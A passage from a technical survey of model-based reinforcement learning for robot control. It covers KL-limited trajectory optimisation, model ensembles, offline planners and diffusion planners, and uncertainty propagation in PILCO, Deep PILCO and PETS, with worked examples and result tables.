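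The local model can also handle contact. When a peg hits the edge of a hole, its velocity changes abruptly, which a smooth model of the whole state space represents badly. Regression at a single time step averages the behaviour on both sides of the contact, weighted by how many trials landed on each. The optimiser then solves a smooth, noisy problem instead of one with an abrupt change.

Fitting a separate model for every time step would normally take many trials. Levine and Abbeel reduce the number by a factor of four to eight by using data from other time steps and earlier iterations as a prior. *Guided Cost Learning* (2016) points out that the KL limit also helps by keeping the dynamics similar from one iteration to the next, so older data remain informative.

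### Turning the limit into a cost

The constraint compares whole trajectories, which depend on the unknown dynamics, but the dynamics cancel. Under the new controller, the probability of a trajectory is

p(τ) = p(s₁) Π p(a_t | s_t) p(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t).

The expression for p̂(τ) differs only in the factors p̂(a_t | s_t). The KL divergence is the average, under p, of the logarithm of p(τ)/p̂(τ). The starting state and the dynamics appear in both numerator and denominator, which leaves

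KL(p(τ) ‖ p̂(τ)) = Σ E[KL(p(a_t | s_t) ‖ p̂(a_t | s_t))],

a derivation that Montgomery and Levine (2016), in *Guided Policy Search as Approximate Mirror Descent*, set out in full. The average is over the states that the new controller visits, and the optimiser calculates these with the fitted model. If the model is wrong, the robot may reach states where the two controllers differ by more than the calculation allowed.

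To solve the constrained problem, the optimiser multiplies the constraint by a number η > 0 and adds it to the objective. After division by η, the problem becomes an ordinary control problem with the modified cost

c̃(s, a) = c(s, a)/η − log p̂(a | s),

plus a term that rewards randomness in the actions. For a one-dimensional Gaussian controller with mean m(s) and standard deviation σ, the quantity −log p̂(a | s) equals (a − m(s))²/(2σ²) plus a constant. The modified cost therefore charges the new controller for departing from what the old one would have done, and a larger η gives this charge more weight.

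Because the model is linear and the optimiser approximates the cost with a quadratic function, linear-quadratic control solves the resulting problem exactly. It works backwards from the last time step, calculating the remaining cost as a quadratic function of the state and finding the best K_t and k_t at each step. The randomness term makes the controller vary its actions more where they affect the remaining cost less.

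The optimiser then compares the resulting KL divergence with ε. It raises η if the new controller has moved too far and lowers η if it could move further, then solves the problem again. These passes require no new trials, and Levine, Wagener and Abbeel (2015), in *Learning Contact-Rich Manipulation Skills with Guided Policy Search*, needed only three to five of them.

### How small the steps are

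Suppose the action is a single number, and the old and new controllers both have a standard deviation of σ = 0.2. If their means differ by d, the KL divergence at that time step is d²/(2σ²). With a limit of ε = 0.1 and a change at only one time step, the largest possible shift is

d = σ√(2ε) = 0.2 × √0.2 ≈ 0.089.

If the controller spreads the change evenly over 100 time steps, each step's share of the limit is 0.001, and its mean can shift by only 0.0089. At that rate, moving every action by 1 would take at least 112 iterations, each with new trials. The allowed shift is also proportional to σ, so a controller that has become nearly deterministic can hardly change under the same limit.

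Levine and colleagues therefore adjust ε during learning. They assume that the predicted improvement grows in proportion to ε, and that the extra cost from model errors grows with ε². Let D be the reduction in cost that the model predicted for the last step, and M the amount by which the actual reduction fell short. The best step size would then have been

ε′ = εD/(2M),

which becomes the next limit. If the robot achieved 80% of the predicted improvement, the limit grows by a factor of 2.5. If it achieved 20%, the limit shrinks to 0.625 of its old value. The break-even point is half the predicted improvement.

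### Results on simulated and real robots

A controller of this kind handles only small variations in the starting position. Guided policy search trains several, each for a different situation, and trains a neural network to imitate their actions. It also adjusts the controllers to act more like the network, so that the network can reproduce what they do.

Levine and Abbeel tested the controllers in simulation on inserting a peg into a slot, moving an octopus arm with 25 degrees of freedom, and swimming. Their method found better controllers with fewer trials than the alternatives they tried. In the three-dimensional peg task, it beat an optimiser that knew the true dynamics, because abrupt contacts cause problems for methods that differentiate the dynamics. PILCO brought the peg to the hole but could not insert it. It learned to swim, but each iteration took about 50 minutes of computation.

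The KL limit alone cannot explain these results. Relative entropy policy search, one of the weaker alternatives, imposes a similar limit but has no dynamics model. It still performed worse than guided policy search even with 500 added samples simulated from fitted linear dynamics.

Levine and colleagues trained controllers on a real robot to stack toy blocks, assemble a toy aeroplane and screw caps onto bottles. Each task took 20 to 25 trials and three to four minutes of interaction. A network trained on four block positions succeeded in 17 of 20 attempts at those positions and in all 25 attempts at five new ones. *End-to-End Training of Deep Visuomotor Policies* (2015) used the same KL-limited update to train robots that act on camera images.

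A local search depends on its starting point, though. Levine and Abbeel started from a demonstration for walking, because finding a gait from scratch is very hard even with a known model.

On a simulated peg task, Montgomery and Levine compared the step-size rule above with a stricter one that also takes smaller steps when the network fails to match its teachers. When the teachers ran the trials, the stricter rule succeeded in 22% of them after six iterations, against 63% for the original rule, but after twelve iterations it succeeded in 93%, against 71%. When the network ran the trials, the stricter rule did worse at both points, with 33% against 48% after six iterations and 85% against 93% after twelve. With three runs per setting, the stricter rule's early delay is clearer than any later benefit.

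### Similar policies can reach distant states

Limiting the KL divergence between trajectories also restricts which states the new controller reaches. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance between two distributions is at most √(KL/2), so with ε = 0.1, no event can become more than about 22 percentage points more or less likely, however unstable the system is. But this bounds only probabilities, so the states themselves can still move a long way.

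In the system s_{t+1} = Ls_t + a_t, L is the sensitivity of the dynamics. The old controller applies actions with a fixed mean and a standard deviation of 0.2, and does not correct deviations in the state. The new one shifts the mean of every action by 0.0089, as in the example above. After 100 steps, the states compare as follows.

| Sensitivity L | Shift in the average state | Standard deviation under the old controller |
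|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.46 |
| 1.0 | 0.89 | 2.0 |
| 1.1 | 1,230 | 6,010 |

The KL divergence between trajectories is 0.1 in every row. In the unstable system the average state moves by more than a thousand units, but the old controller's trajectories were already spread so widely that the new ones are hard to distinguish from them. This is still a problem for a planner, because twenty trials cover such a wide range sparsely and a linear model is unlikely to fit all of it. The KL limit keeps plans near the data only if the old controller already kept the system reasonably stable.

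Rare failures are a problem even in stable systems. If a robot falls in 1% of trials with the old controller, then under a KL limit of 0.1 the new one can still fall in up to about 8%. There is an 82% chance that twenty trials with the old controller would include no falls, so the model would probably have no data on falling.

Many methods limit how much the policies differ in each state rather than over the whole trajectory. Montgomery and Levine prove that if the KL divergence between the policies at time t is at most ε_t in every state, the total variation distance between their state distributions is at most 2Σ√(2ε_t). For 100 steps with ε_t = 0.001, this bound is 8.9, which is uninformative because the distance cannot exceed 1. Pinsker's inequality still gives a bound of 0.22. Montgomery and Levine call their bound very loose and found that optimising it directly made learning very slow.

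### Trust regions inside a learned ensemble

Guided policy search gathers new data after every limited step. Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues (2018), in *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization*, instead take many limited steps inside a learned model before returning to the real system. Their method, ME-TRPO, works as follows:

1. Collect 3,000 real steps with the current policy, or 6,000 for the humanoid.
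2. Train an ensemble of neural networks on all the data so far.
3. Generate 50,000 predicted steps, choosing a random member of the ensemble for each. Improve the policy on them with trust-region policy optimisation (TRPO), which limits the average KL divergence between the policies before and after an update, here to 0.01.
4. After every five updates, estimate the policy's return in each member of the ensemble. Continue with step 3 while more than 70% of the members predict an improvement. If the policy keeps failing this test for 25 updates, return to step 1.

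The limit of 0.01 applies to the average time step, so over a 100-step trajectory it adds up to 1, ten times the limit in the earlier example. The limit also applies to each update separately. If successive updates move a Gaussian policy's mean in the same direction, the distance from the original policy grows with the number of updates, and the KL divergence grows with the square of that number. Ten updates can therefore produce a divergence of 1 at every time step. The limit stabilises each update but does not keep the policy near the one that gathered the data.

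An experiment with a single network instead of the ensemble confirms that the KL limit is not enough. In a swimming task, the policy's predicted return rose during each round of training while its real return fell. Ensembles of 5, 10 and 20 networks gave progressively better results, most clearly on the harder half-cheetah and ant tasks. Using the ensemble's average or median prediction did not stop the policy from exploiting errors on the half-cheetah, whereas choosing a random member at each step was the most robust. Much of the protection that ME-TRPO's KL limit appears to provide therefore comes from its use of model uncertainty.

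With the full ensemble, ME-TRPO matched model-free methods on six simulated robots with about a hundredth of the data. It needed a lot of computation, with a run taking about 10 hours for the swimmer and 110 hours for the ant, most of it spent training the networks.

Kurutach and colleagues also tried ending each round according to the policy's true return, which an agent would not normally know. This did worse than using the ensemble's vote. They attribute the result to excessive caution, which made the policy explore too little and gave the model poorer data to learn from. When an agent can still collect data, staying close to familiar behaviour therefore slows the improvement of both the model and the policy.

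### Planning around recorded behaviour

Guided policy search can move far from its first controller in many small steps because it collects new data with each new controller. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent has only a fixed dataset, so a planner has to stay near the same recorded behaviour throughout.

Argenson and Dulac-Arnold (2020), in *Model-Based Offline Planning*, build this restriction into the search for actions. Their planner, MBOP, trains three ensembles on the dataset: a dynamics model, a cloned policy that imitates the recorded actions, and a value function that estimates the return beyond the planning horizon. MBOP uses model predictive control, and at each real step it generates many rollouts, choosing each action by adding noise to the cloned policy's action and blending the result with the previous plan. It then averages the actions across rollouts, weighting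 each rollout by exp(κR), where R is its predicted return and κ controls how strongly the average favors rollouts with higher predicted returns.

On a cart-pole swing-up task, MBOP learned a near-optimal policy from 5,000 recorded steps, about 50 seconds of operation. It scored 803, while the cloned policy alone scored 229. It is less clear how much the restriction contributed, because removing the cloned policy lowered the score to 606, but removing the value function as well gave 727, and scores varied widely between runs.

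The quality of the recorded behaviour makes a large difference. Argenson and Dulac-Arnold tested MBOP on three simulated robots, with four kinds of dataset for each. "Random" data come from random actions, "medium" data from a partly trained policy, and "medium-expert" data from both a partly trained policy and an expert. "Mixed" data contain everything a policy did while it was learning.

*Model-Based Offline Planning with Trajectory Pruning* (Zhan, Zhu and Xu, 2021) argues that MBOP stays too close to its cloned policy, and proposes a planner called MOPP. MOPP samples actions more widely around the cloned policy and prefers those with a high estimated value. It then discards rollouts in which the members of the dynamics ensemble disagree too much at any step. If fewer than 20% of the rollouts remain, it brings back the least uncertain of the discarded ones.

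The table gives scores averaged over the three robots, where 0 is a random policy and 100 is an expert. MBPO is trained on the same data but is not restricted to recorded behaviour.

| Dataset | MBOP's cloned policy | MBOP | MOPP | MBPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 3 | 8 | 10 | 15 |
| Medium | 33 | 45 | 52 | 15 |
| Mixed | 7 | 21 | 31 | 40 |
| Medium-expert | 57 | 77 | 98 | 24 |

Planning improved on the cloned policy with every kind of data. On the medium and medium-expert datasets, both planners did far better than MBPO. On the random and mixed datasets they did worse, although varied data should help a dynamics model. Planning works badly when the search is centred on a poor or inconsistent policy. If half the recorded policies push a cart left and half push it right, a clone trained to minimise squared error will learn to push in neither direction.

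MOPP's wider search recovered part of this loss. It beat MBOP on ten of the twelve datasets, though by less than one point on three of them. On the two-legged walker with medium-expert data, Zhan and colleagues found that moderately wider sampling helped, but very wide sampling left too few reliable rollouts for the filter to choose from. An intermediate limit on disagreement worked better than a very strict or very loose one. Some actions outside the data are therefore worth considering, provided the planner can reject those whose outcomes its model cannot predict.

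### Generating whole trajectories

A planner can also learn what recorded trajectories look like as a whole. *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis* (Janner, Du and colleagues, 2022) does this with Diffuser, a diffusion model like those that generate images. During training, Diffuser adds random noise to recorded sequences of states and actions and learns to remove it. To plan, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time from all the time steps together. At each stage it shifts the plan slightly toward a higher predicted return and resets the first state to the robot's actual state. Like MBOP, Diffuser makes a new plan after every action.

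Diffuser never feeds one predicted state into the prediction of the next, so it avoids the compounding errors of ordinary rollouts. But its plans are not guaranteed to obey the true dynamics exactly, and they are plausible only to the extent that they resemble the data.

In its basic form, the method aims to sample plans with a probability proportional to p(τ)exp(R(τ)), where p(τ) is the learned distribution of recorded trajectories and R(τ) is the return. This is also the distribution q that maximises

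E_q[R(τ)] − KL(q ‖ p).

Guided policy search and Diffuser both trade off return against KL divergence, but guided policy search measures the divergence from its latest controller, while Diffuser measures it from the recorded data.

Diffuser can stay close to the data without repeating whole trajectories. Each stage of noise removal uses only neighbouring time steps, so the model can join familiar segments in new ways. After training only on straight paths, it produced V-shaped ones. A planner of this kind can therefore reach a goal that no recorded trajectory reached, if the data cover each part of the route.

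In *What Makes a Good Diffusion Planner for Decision Making?*, Lu, Han and colleagues (2025) trained and evaluated more than 6,000 diffusion models and found that generating plans without steering them towards high returns, then choosing the best, can work better than steering. One possible reason is that every candidate then comes unaltered from the learned distribution. Choosing the best of N plans moves the distribution by a KL divergence of at most ln N − (N − 1)/N, about 2.9 for 50 plans, whereas steering has no such built-in limit.

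Some diffusion planners generate only states and use a separate model to choose the action that leads to the next state. An and Zhou (2026) point out in *DPDP* that if several actions could reach the planned state, this model favours the one most common in the data, even if it was a poor one. DPDP replaces these frequencies with the preferences of a policy trained to choose high-value actions, and a parameter β controls how far the replacement goes.

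Suppose two actions are equally likely to reach the planned state. The data contain them in the proportions 90% and 10%, while the value-trained policy gives them probabilities of 30% and 70%. The original planner chooses the second action 10% of the time. DPDP chooses it 70% of the time at β = 1 and 34% at β = 2, approaching 10% as β grows.

DPDP achieved a higher average return than its underlying planner on walking and running tasks and on two sets of mazes. It also beat the value-trained policy acting alone in the mazes, but on the walking and running tasks it only narrowed that policy's lead over the planner. This suggests that an explicit plan helps most when the goal is far away.

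## Carrying model uncertainty forward through a prediction

Unlike data-close planning, uncertainty propagation lets a plan leave the data, but it predicts a distribution over states at each step instead of a single state. If that distribution widens where the model has little data, the planner can judge a plan by its average result across the predicted outcomes. Some methods calculate the distribution with formulas for its mean and covariance. Others represent it with particles, each with its own rollout.

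### One step with a Gaussian process

PILCO, which Deisenroth and Rasmussen (2011), in *PILCO*, introduced, is the best-known method that uses formulas. Its dynamics model is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. Under this distribution, the function's values at any set of inputs are jointly Gaussian, and values at nearby inputs are strongly correlated. The covariance between the values at inputs z and z′ is

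k(z, z′) = σ_f² exp(−½ Σ (z_i − z′_i)²/ℓ_i²),

where z contains both the state and the action. The parameter σ_f determines how much the function varies. Each length-scale ℓ_i determines how far apart two inputs must be in dimension i before their values are almost unrelated.

The model predicts the change in the state, Δ, with a separate Gaussian process for each state variable. Let y be the changes observed at n recorded inputs. The prediction for a new input z is then Gaussian with

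mean m(z) = kᵀ(K + σ_w²I)⁻¹y and variance v(z) = k(z, z) − kᵀ(K + σ_w²I)⁻¹k.

Here k is the list of covariances between z and the recorded inputs, K is the matrix of covariances among those inputs, and σ_w² is the variance of the noise in the environment.

Suppose the agent has recorded a single transition, in which the state changed by 0.5. With one input dimension, σ_f = ℓ = 1 and no noise, the formulas give these predictions:

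| Distance from the recorded input | Predicted change | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 1.00 |

A Gaussian process's uncertainty is guaranteed by its formula to grow with distance from the data, unlike an ensemble's. But the formula relies on the assumption that the function is equally smooth everywhere. This assumption fails when a robot's foot hits the ground, and the standard deviations can then be wrong too.

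### Predicting from an uncertain state

After the first step, the agent has a distribution over states, and the next prediction has to start from all of them. Passing a Gaussian through a nonlinear function produces a distribution that is not Gaussian and has no simple formula. PILCO replaces it with a Gaussian that has the same mean and covariance, an approximation called moment matching. With the covariance function above, PILCO can calculate this mean and covariance exactly.

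For a single state variable, the change has

mean μ_Δ = E[m(z)] and variance Σ_Δ = E[v(z)] + Var[m(z)] + σ_w²,

where the averages run over the uncertain input. The term E[v(z)] is the model's own uncertainty, averaged over all the places the state might be. The term Var[m(z)] is the spread that arises because different states change by different amounts. PILCO then updates the state distribution:

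μ_{t+1} = μ_t + μ_Δ

Σ_{t+1} = Σ_t + Σ_Δ + cov[x_t, Δ_t] + cov[Δ_t, x_t].

The covariance terms let the predicted uncertainty shrink when a good controller corrects deviations. Suppose a cart's position has a variance of 1, and the controller removes half of any deviation at each step, plus or minus an independent error with a variance of 0.04. The change in position then has a variance of 0.25 + 0.04 = 0.29 and a covariance of −0.5 with the position. The new variance is 1 + 0.29 + 2(−0.5) = 0.29. Without the covariance terms it would be 1.29, as if the controller had increased the uncertainty.

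Linearisation, an alternative that takes less computation, replaces the curve m(z) with its tangent at the average input. This can badly underestimate the spread. For example, gravity's turning effect on a pendulum is proportional to the sine of its angle from the vertical, which peaks when the pendulum is horizontal. Suppose the pendulum is predicted to be horizontal on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5 radians in its angle. The tangent there is flat, so linearisation gives a sine of 1 with no spread. The correct mean is 0.88 and the correct standard deviation is 0.16. Linearisation also evaluates the model's uncertainty only at the average input, so it ignores the chance that the state has reached a region with less data.

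### The policy gradient

PILCO uses these predictions to train a policy in a loop:

1. Apply random actions to the system and record the transitions.
2. Fit the Gaussian processes to all the data so far.
3. Predict the state distribution at every step up to the horizon under the current policy, and add up the expected costs.
4. Change the policy's parameters θ in the direction that lowers this total, and return to step 3 until the policy stops improving.
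5. Run the policy on the real system for one trial, add the data, and return to step 2.

Step 4 needs no trial and error, because PILCO can differentiate the whole prediction. Let C_t be the expected cost at step t. By the chain rule,

dC_t/dθ = (∂C_t/∂μ_t)(dμ_t/dθ) + (∂C_t/∂Σ_t)(dΣ_t/dθ).

The derivative of the mean follows from the previous step,

dμ_t/dθ = (∂μ_t/∂μ_{t−1})(dμ_{t−1}/dθ) + (∂μ_t/∂Σ_{t−1})(dΣ_{t−1}/dθ) + ∂μ_t/∂θ,

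and the derivative of the covariance has the same form. The last term is the direct effect of the parameters on the latest action, and the other two carry forward the effects of earlier actions. Because the covariance appears throughout, the optimiser can improve a policy by making its outcome more predictable as well as by moving the average outcome closer to the target.

The cart-pole controller has 305 parameters, and one pass through the prediction gives all 305 derivatives. Estimating them by changing one parameter at a time would take at least 305 additional predictions. Computing them all in one pass requires a closed formula for every part of the calculation, which restricts the choice of covariance function, policy and cost function. PILCO's default cost function, which levels off far from the target, meets this requirement.

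### PILCO's results and its computational cost

Deisenroth and colleagues compared moment matching with linearisation on two simulated tasks, swinging up a cart-pole and swinging up a double pendulum with a motor at each joint. They ran PILCO from eight random starting points, for 15 trials on the cart-pole and 30 on the double pendulum. After each round of learning, they tested the controller from 20 initial states. They counted a test as a success if the pendulum's tip stayed close to its target for the last half second.

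With moment matching, PILCO had a success rate of about 95% on both tasks. With linearisation, the rate was about 83% on the cart-pole and 80% on the double pendulum. Deisenroth and colleagues attribute the difference to linearisation underestimating variances, which left the optimiser stuck in poor solutions. Overconfident predictions often got worse as PILCO carried them further ahead.

PILCO needed very little experience on a range of tasks, as these figures from its two papers show:

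| Task | Experience needed |
|---|---|
| Swing-up on a physical cart-pole | 17.5 seconds |
| Balancing a simulated unicycle | About 30 seconds |
| Swing-up of a simulated double pendulum on a cart | 60 to 90 seconds |
| Stacking five blocks with a $370 robot arm | 230 seconds |

The unicycle controller succeeded in about 93% of 1,000 test runs, and some failures began from positions the motors were too weak to correct.

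Propagating uncertainty is computationally demanding. For n recorded transitions, D input dimensions and E predicted variables, one step of moment matching takes time proportional to n²E²D, while linearisation takes time proportional to n²ED and was 5 to 10 times faster when measured. Fitting a full Gaussian process takes time proportional to n³. Doubling the data therefore makes fitting take eight times as long and each prediction four times as long. Deisenroth and colleagues switched to an approximate Gaussian process after 300 transitions, which is only 30 seconds of cart-pole data.

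### Deep PILCO

Neural networks can handle more data and more state variables, but they have no formulas for propagating a distribution. Gal, McAllister and Rasmussen, in *Improving PILCO with Bayesian Neural Network Dynamics Models*, therefore used particles. Their method, Deep PILCO, estimates epistemic uncertainty with dropout, which switches off a random selection of the network's units. Each selection, called a mask, defines a slightly different network, and the variety among these networks stands for the model's uncertainty. A prediction works as follows:

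1. Draw a set of starting states and give each particle its own mask, which it keeps for the whole rollout.
2. Move every particle forward one step with its own network.
3. Calculate the particles' mean and standard deviation, discard the particles, and draw new ones from a Gaussian with those values.
4. Return to step 2 until the horizon, then average the cost over the particles and differentiate it to improve the policy.

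Step 3 is moment matching with samples, and Gal and colleagues found it crucial. An earlier attempt to use particles in PILCO had failed because the policy optimiser ran into many poor local solutions. With moment matching, if a policy makes the particles split into separate groups, the fitted Gaussian is wide and covers many high-cost states, so the optimiser avoids that policy. Such a split often comes just before a loss of control.

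On the cart-pole swing-up, Deep PILCO matched PILCO's cost within 26 trials and then reached a cost of 0.3, against 0.4 for PILCO, averaged over four runs. Its first 40 trials took 5.85 hours of computation and PILCO's took 20.7 hours, but only Deep PILCO ran on a graphics processor.

Deep PILCO needed somewhat more trials than PILCO. In *Synthesizing Neural Network Controllers with Probabilistic Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Gamboa Higuera, Meger and Dudek (2018) closed this gap on the cart-pole by using 100 particles instead of 10, limiting the size of the gradient, and keeping the same random numbers throughout each policy search. Fixing the random numbers prevents a policy from looking better just because it had luckier draws.

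On a double pendulum on a cart, the original Deep PILCO with its usual type of controller failed to learn. The improved version succeeded after 126 seconds of experience, compared with a published figure of 84 seconds for PILCO. It also learned four swimming manoeuvres for a simulated six-legged underwater robot, with 13 state variables and 18 action variables, in at most 50 trials each. The computation needed for PILCO's formulas rises steeply with the number of state variables, so particles should help most on tasks of this size.

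### Ensembles and trajectory sampling

Deep PILCO still forces its particles into a Gaussian at every step. Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, removed this step in a method called PETS, which became a standard reference for later work. It also has no trained policy, and plans by model predictive control:

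1. Train five networks, each on its own random resample of the recorded transitions. Each network outputs a Gaussian over the next state.
2. At every real step, propose many candidate action sequences.
3. For each candidate, start 20 particles at the current state and assign each to one of the networks. Move each particle forward by drawing its next state from its network's Gaussian.
4. Average the total reward over the particles. Concentrate the proposals around the best candidates and repeat from step 2 a few times.
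5. Execute the first action of the best sequence and plan again from the resulting state. Retrain the networks after each trial.

The particles spread because the draws are random and the networks differ. The draws depend on the variance that a network outputs, which can take any value far from the training data. In practice, this variance sometimes fell to zero or grew extremely large, so Chua and colleagues kept it within the range that the network had produced on the training data.

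PETS matched the final performance of Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used model-free method, in fewer than 100 trials on all four test tasks: the cart-pole, two tasks for a seven-jointed robot arm, and the half-cheetah. On the half-cheetah, it needed an eighth as much data as Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) and a 125th as much as PPO. A Gaussian process with moment matching did slightly better on the cart-pole but was too slow to run on the other three tasks.

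Chua and colleagues also varied the model and the propagation method separately, and found that the choice of model mattered more. Probabilistic ensembles did best on every task except the cart-pole, and a single network without uncertainty did worst. More elaborate ways of propagating uncertainty improved only slightly on carrying forward the average prediction. Moment matching was competitive on small tasks but unreliable on the half-cheetah. When they added noise to the cart-pole's actions, however, only ensembles with uncertainty propagation generally performed consistently.

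These results make the case for uncertainty propagation less clear. Much of PETS's advantage seems to come from a better model, and replanning at every step limits the harm from a poor long-range prediction. A policy trained over a long horizon without replanning depends more on an accurate estimate of the spread of predictions.

### One unknown world or a new one at every step

PETS has two versions. In one, each particle keeps the same network for the whole rollout, and in the other, it draws a new network at every step. This choice can change the predicted uncertainty by a factor of ten.

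Suppose a robot boat drifts sideways by a constant amount d at every step. The agent doesn't know d, but estimates it from data as zero with a standard deviation of 0.1. If each particle draws d once and keeps it, its sideways position after t steps is td. The standard deviation across particles is then 0.1t, which is 10 after 100 steps. If each particle instead draws a new d at every step, the variances add up to 100 × 0.01 = 1 after 100 steps, so the standard deviation is only 1.

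Only the first calculation correctly treats the boat's drift as fixed but unknown, so an error in the estimate pushes the prediction in the same direction at every step. The second treats the drift as changing at random, and most of the changes cancel out. That would be right for gusts of wind, which are aleatoric, but wrong for a constant the agent has yet to learn. If rocks cover every position more than 3 units to the right, the first calculation gives a 38% probability that the boat is on them at step 100, while the second gives 0.13%.

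PILCO makes the second calculation, because it treats model uncertainty as independent noise at each step. In the true belief, a boat that is far to the right after t steps probably has a rightward drift. Its position and its next change therefore have a covariance of 0.01t, and the variance grows by 0.01(2t + 1) in the next step. PILCO averages over all possible drifts again at each step, so its covariance update uses a covariance of zero and adds only 0.01 to the variance. Deisenroth and colleagues acknowledge that this can underestimate model uncertainty. They add that moment matching usually errs on the side of caution, but the two errors are not guaranteed to cancel.

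Deep PILCO still has most of this problem because of its Gaussian refit, even though each particle keeps its mask, which Gal and colleagues present as an advantage over PILCO. In the boat example, the particles with a rightward drift are further right after the first step. The algorithm then discards their positions and draws new ones at random, so a particle with a rightward drift is as likely to start the next step on the left as on the right. This removes the covariance between position and drift, and with many particles the standard deviation after 100 steps is again 1. A particle must keep both its model and its own position to represent a constant drift.

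Real model errors usually lie between these extremes. A model may underestimate friction in one region and overestimate it in another, so its errors are similar from one step to the next but not over the whole rollout. Suppose the errors at neighbouring steps have a correlation of ρ, and those j steps apart have a correlation of ρ^j. With the same 0.1 per step, the results after 100 steps are:

| Correlation ρ | Standard deviation after 100 steps |
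|---|---|
| 0 (redrawn at every step) | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 4.1 |
| 0.99 | 8.6 |
| 1 (kept throughout) | 10 |

Redrawing the model at each step underestimates the uncertainty more when the model's errors change slowly along the rollout. A short horizon or a stabilising controller reduces the difference. After 25 steps, PILCO's horizon on the cart-pole, the standard deviation in the boat example is 2.5 if one model is kept throughout and 0.5 if the model is redrawn at each step. If a controller removes 10% of the boat's deviation at each step, these standard deviations level off at 1.0 and 0.23. These effects may partly explain why PILCO works well despite assuming that model errors are independent between steps.

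Chua and colleagues point out that keeping each particle on the same network also separates the two kinds of uncertainty in a long prediction. The average variance among particles that share a network is aleatoric, and the variance between the networks' average predictions is epistemic. Suppose the five networks predict average positions for the boat of −10, −4, 0, 4 and 10, each with a standard deviation of 1 from gusts. The epistemic variance is 46.4 and the aleatoric variance is 1, so more data could remove almost all the uncertainty. An exploring agent needs this distinction because it learns nothing from visiting places where the only uncertainty is noise.

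But five networks give only five guesses about the dynamics. Even if they were random draws from the correct posterior, a standard deviation estimated from five values would typically be off by about a third. In practice, the networks can also all be wrong in the same direction.

Redrawing the model from the ensemble at every step, as MBPO and ME-TRPO do, can also help a planner because it makes the errors of any one network hard to exploit. The policy cannot rely on getting the same network for two steps in a row. In the ME-TRPO experiments, redrawing at every step was more robust than using the average prediction or keeping one network for a whole rollout. Redrawing therefore seems better justified as protection against exploitation than as an estimate of how far off a prediction could be.

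### Futures that split

A Gaussian has a single peak, so it cannot represent a future that splits into separate possibilities. Suppose a pendulum starts almost upright and is equally likely to fall left or right. A moment later its angle is close to either −1.5 or 1.5 radians, with a standard deviation of 0.1 around each. A Gaussian with the same overall mean and variance has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 1.5. It assigns a 26% probability to the pendulum being within half a radian of upright, although the pendulum is almost never there. A planner that relied on this prediction would overestimate how well the policy balances the pendulum.

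The error can also make a policy look worse than it is. If a pendulum could swing up successfully on either side, the Gaussian would also cover the unsuccessful states in between. Deisenroth and colleagues observed such a split early in learning on the double pendulum. PILCO resolved it by learning a controller that brought the trajectories together, after which the Gaussian fitted well. This is convenient if bringing them together is also a good way to do the task, but the approximation itself pushes the optimiser towards such controllers.

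Bogoclu, Vosshall and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Gaussian Covariance Network with Trajectory Sampling for Data-Efficient Policy Search*, tested how much the Gaussian approximation matters. They compared six combinations of model and propagation method on four small control tasks, with 20 repetitions each. They trained a policy in every case, which removes the effect of PETS's constant replanning. The models were an ordinary Gaussian process, an ensemble of five networks, and a Gaussian process in which a neural network sets length-scales that vary from place to place. For the last two models, they compared free-running particles with particles refitted to a Gaussian at every step, as in Deep PILCO.

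Free-running particles did better with both models. In the double-pendulum balancing task, where a fall ends the trial, both models produced good policies with free-running particles and failed with refitted ones. On the mountain car task, where a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a slope, almost every combination did well, but the two with refitting did worse than the others. Bogoclu and colleagues think the Gaussian probably fits the true distributions poorly. In one example, the distribution of a pendulum's position was lopsided after one step.

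The evidence against PILCO's exact formulas is weaker. On the pendulum swing-up, PILCO was among the three best methods, while the same Gaussian process with free-running particles was not. On the double pendulum, both gave moderate results. The ordinary Gaussian process may have limited both, since a more flexible model did much better. The comparison also doesn't settle whether a particle should keep the same model throughout a prediction. The variable-length-scale method, which learned from the least data overall, samples a new change in state from the model's full uncertainty at every step, so, like PILCO, it treats epistemic uncertainty as independent noise.

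### Sampling a whole function

A Gaussian process can represent both splitting futures and persistent errors if each particle follows one function drawn from it. A particle can build up such a function as it goes:

1. Predict the first change as a Gaussian, and draw a value from it.
2. Add the drawn value to this particle's copy of the data, as if the agent had observed it without noise.
3. Predict the next change from the enlarged data, draw a value, and continue in the same way.

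In the boat example, the first draw fixes the particle's drift, and every later prediction repeats it. If a particle returns to a state it has already visited and takes the same action, it gets the same change. Random noise from the environment still has to be added at each step, but it is not stored in the particle's copy of the data. Because the particles are not fitted to a common Gaussian, some can fall left and others right.

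Every particle now has its own growing dataset, which makes the method slow for long rollouts. A faster approximation represents the unknown function as a weighted sum of fixed waves, with Gaussian uncertainty about the weights. Drawing the weights once gives a particle one function to use for the whole rollout. Gamboa Higuera and colleagues used this kind of Gaussian process, called a sparse spectrum model, in the version of PILCO they compared with their own method.

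Particles that follow the predicted distribution more closely can make a policy harder to train, though. The Gaussian refit smooths the objective, and Gal and colleagues found that they needed it. Chua and colleagues failed in early attempts to train a policy by differentiating through their ensemble, and they suspected that chaotic gradients were the cause. PETS avoids this problem because it compares candidate plans by their predicted rewards, which requires no gradients.

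Neural networks can also provide whole functions with little computation. In *Gibbs Variational Last Layers for Long-Horizon Dynamics Learning*, Brunzema, Hose and Trimpe (2026) use a network in which only the last layer's weights are uncertain. One draw of these weights, held fixed throughout a rollout, gives what they call "one consistent dynamics hypothesis". This method needs only one network and can draw an unlimited number of functions, whereas an ensemble has one for each member.

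Predictions can be inaccurate even when the function stays fixed throughout a rollout. Brunzema and colleagues trained the same network in different ways on recordings of the Mini Wheelbot, a balancing one-wheeled robot, and predicted 100 steps ahead with one draw of the weights per rollout. The usual training method scores each one-step prediction separately, while the most successful alternative scores the model on its own rollouts and limits the influence of very large errors.

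| Training | Median squared error after 1 step | Median error after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| One-step predictions | 0.005 | 0.371 |
| The model's own rollouts | 0.010 | 0.021 |

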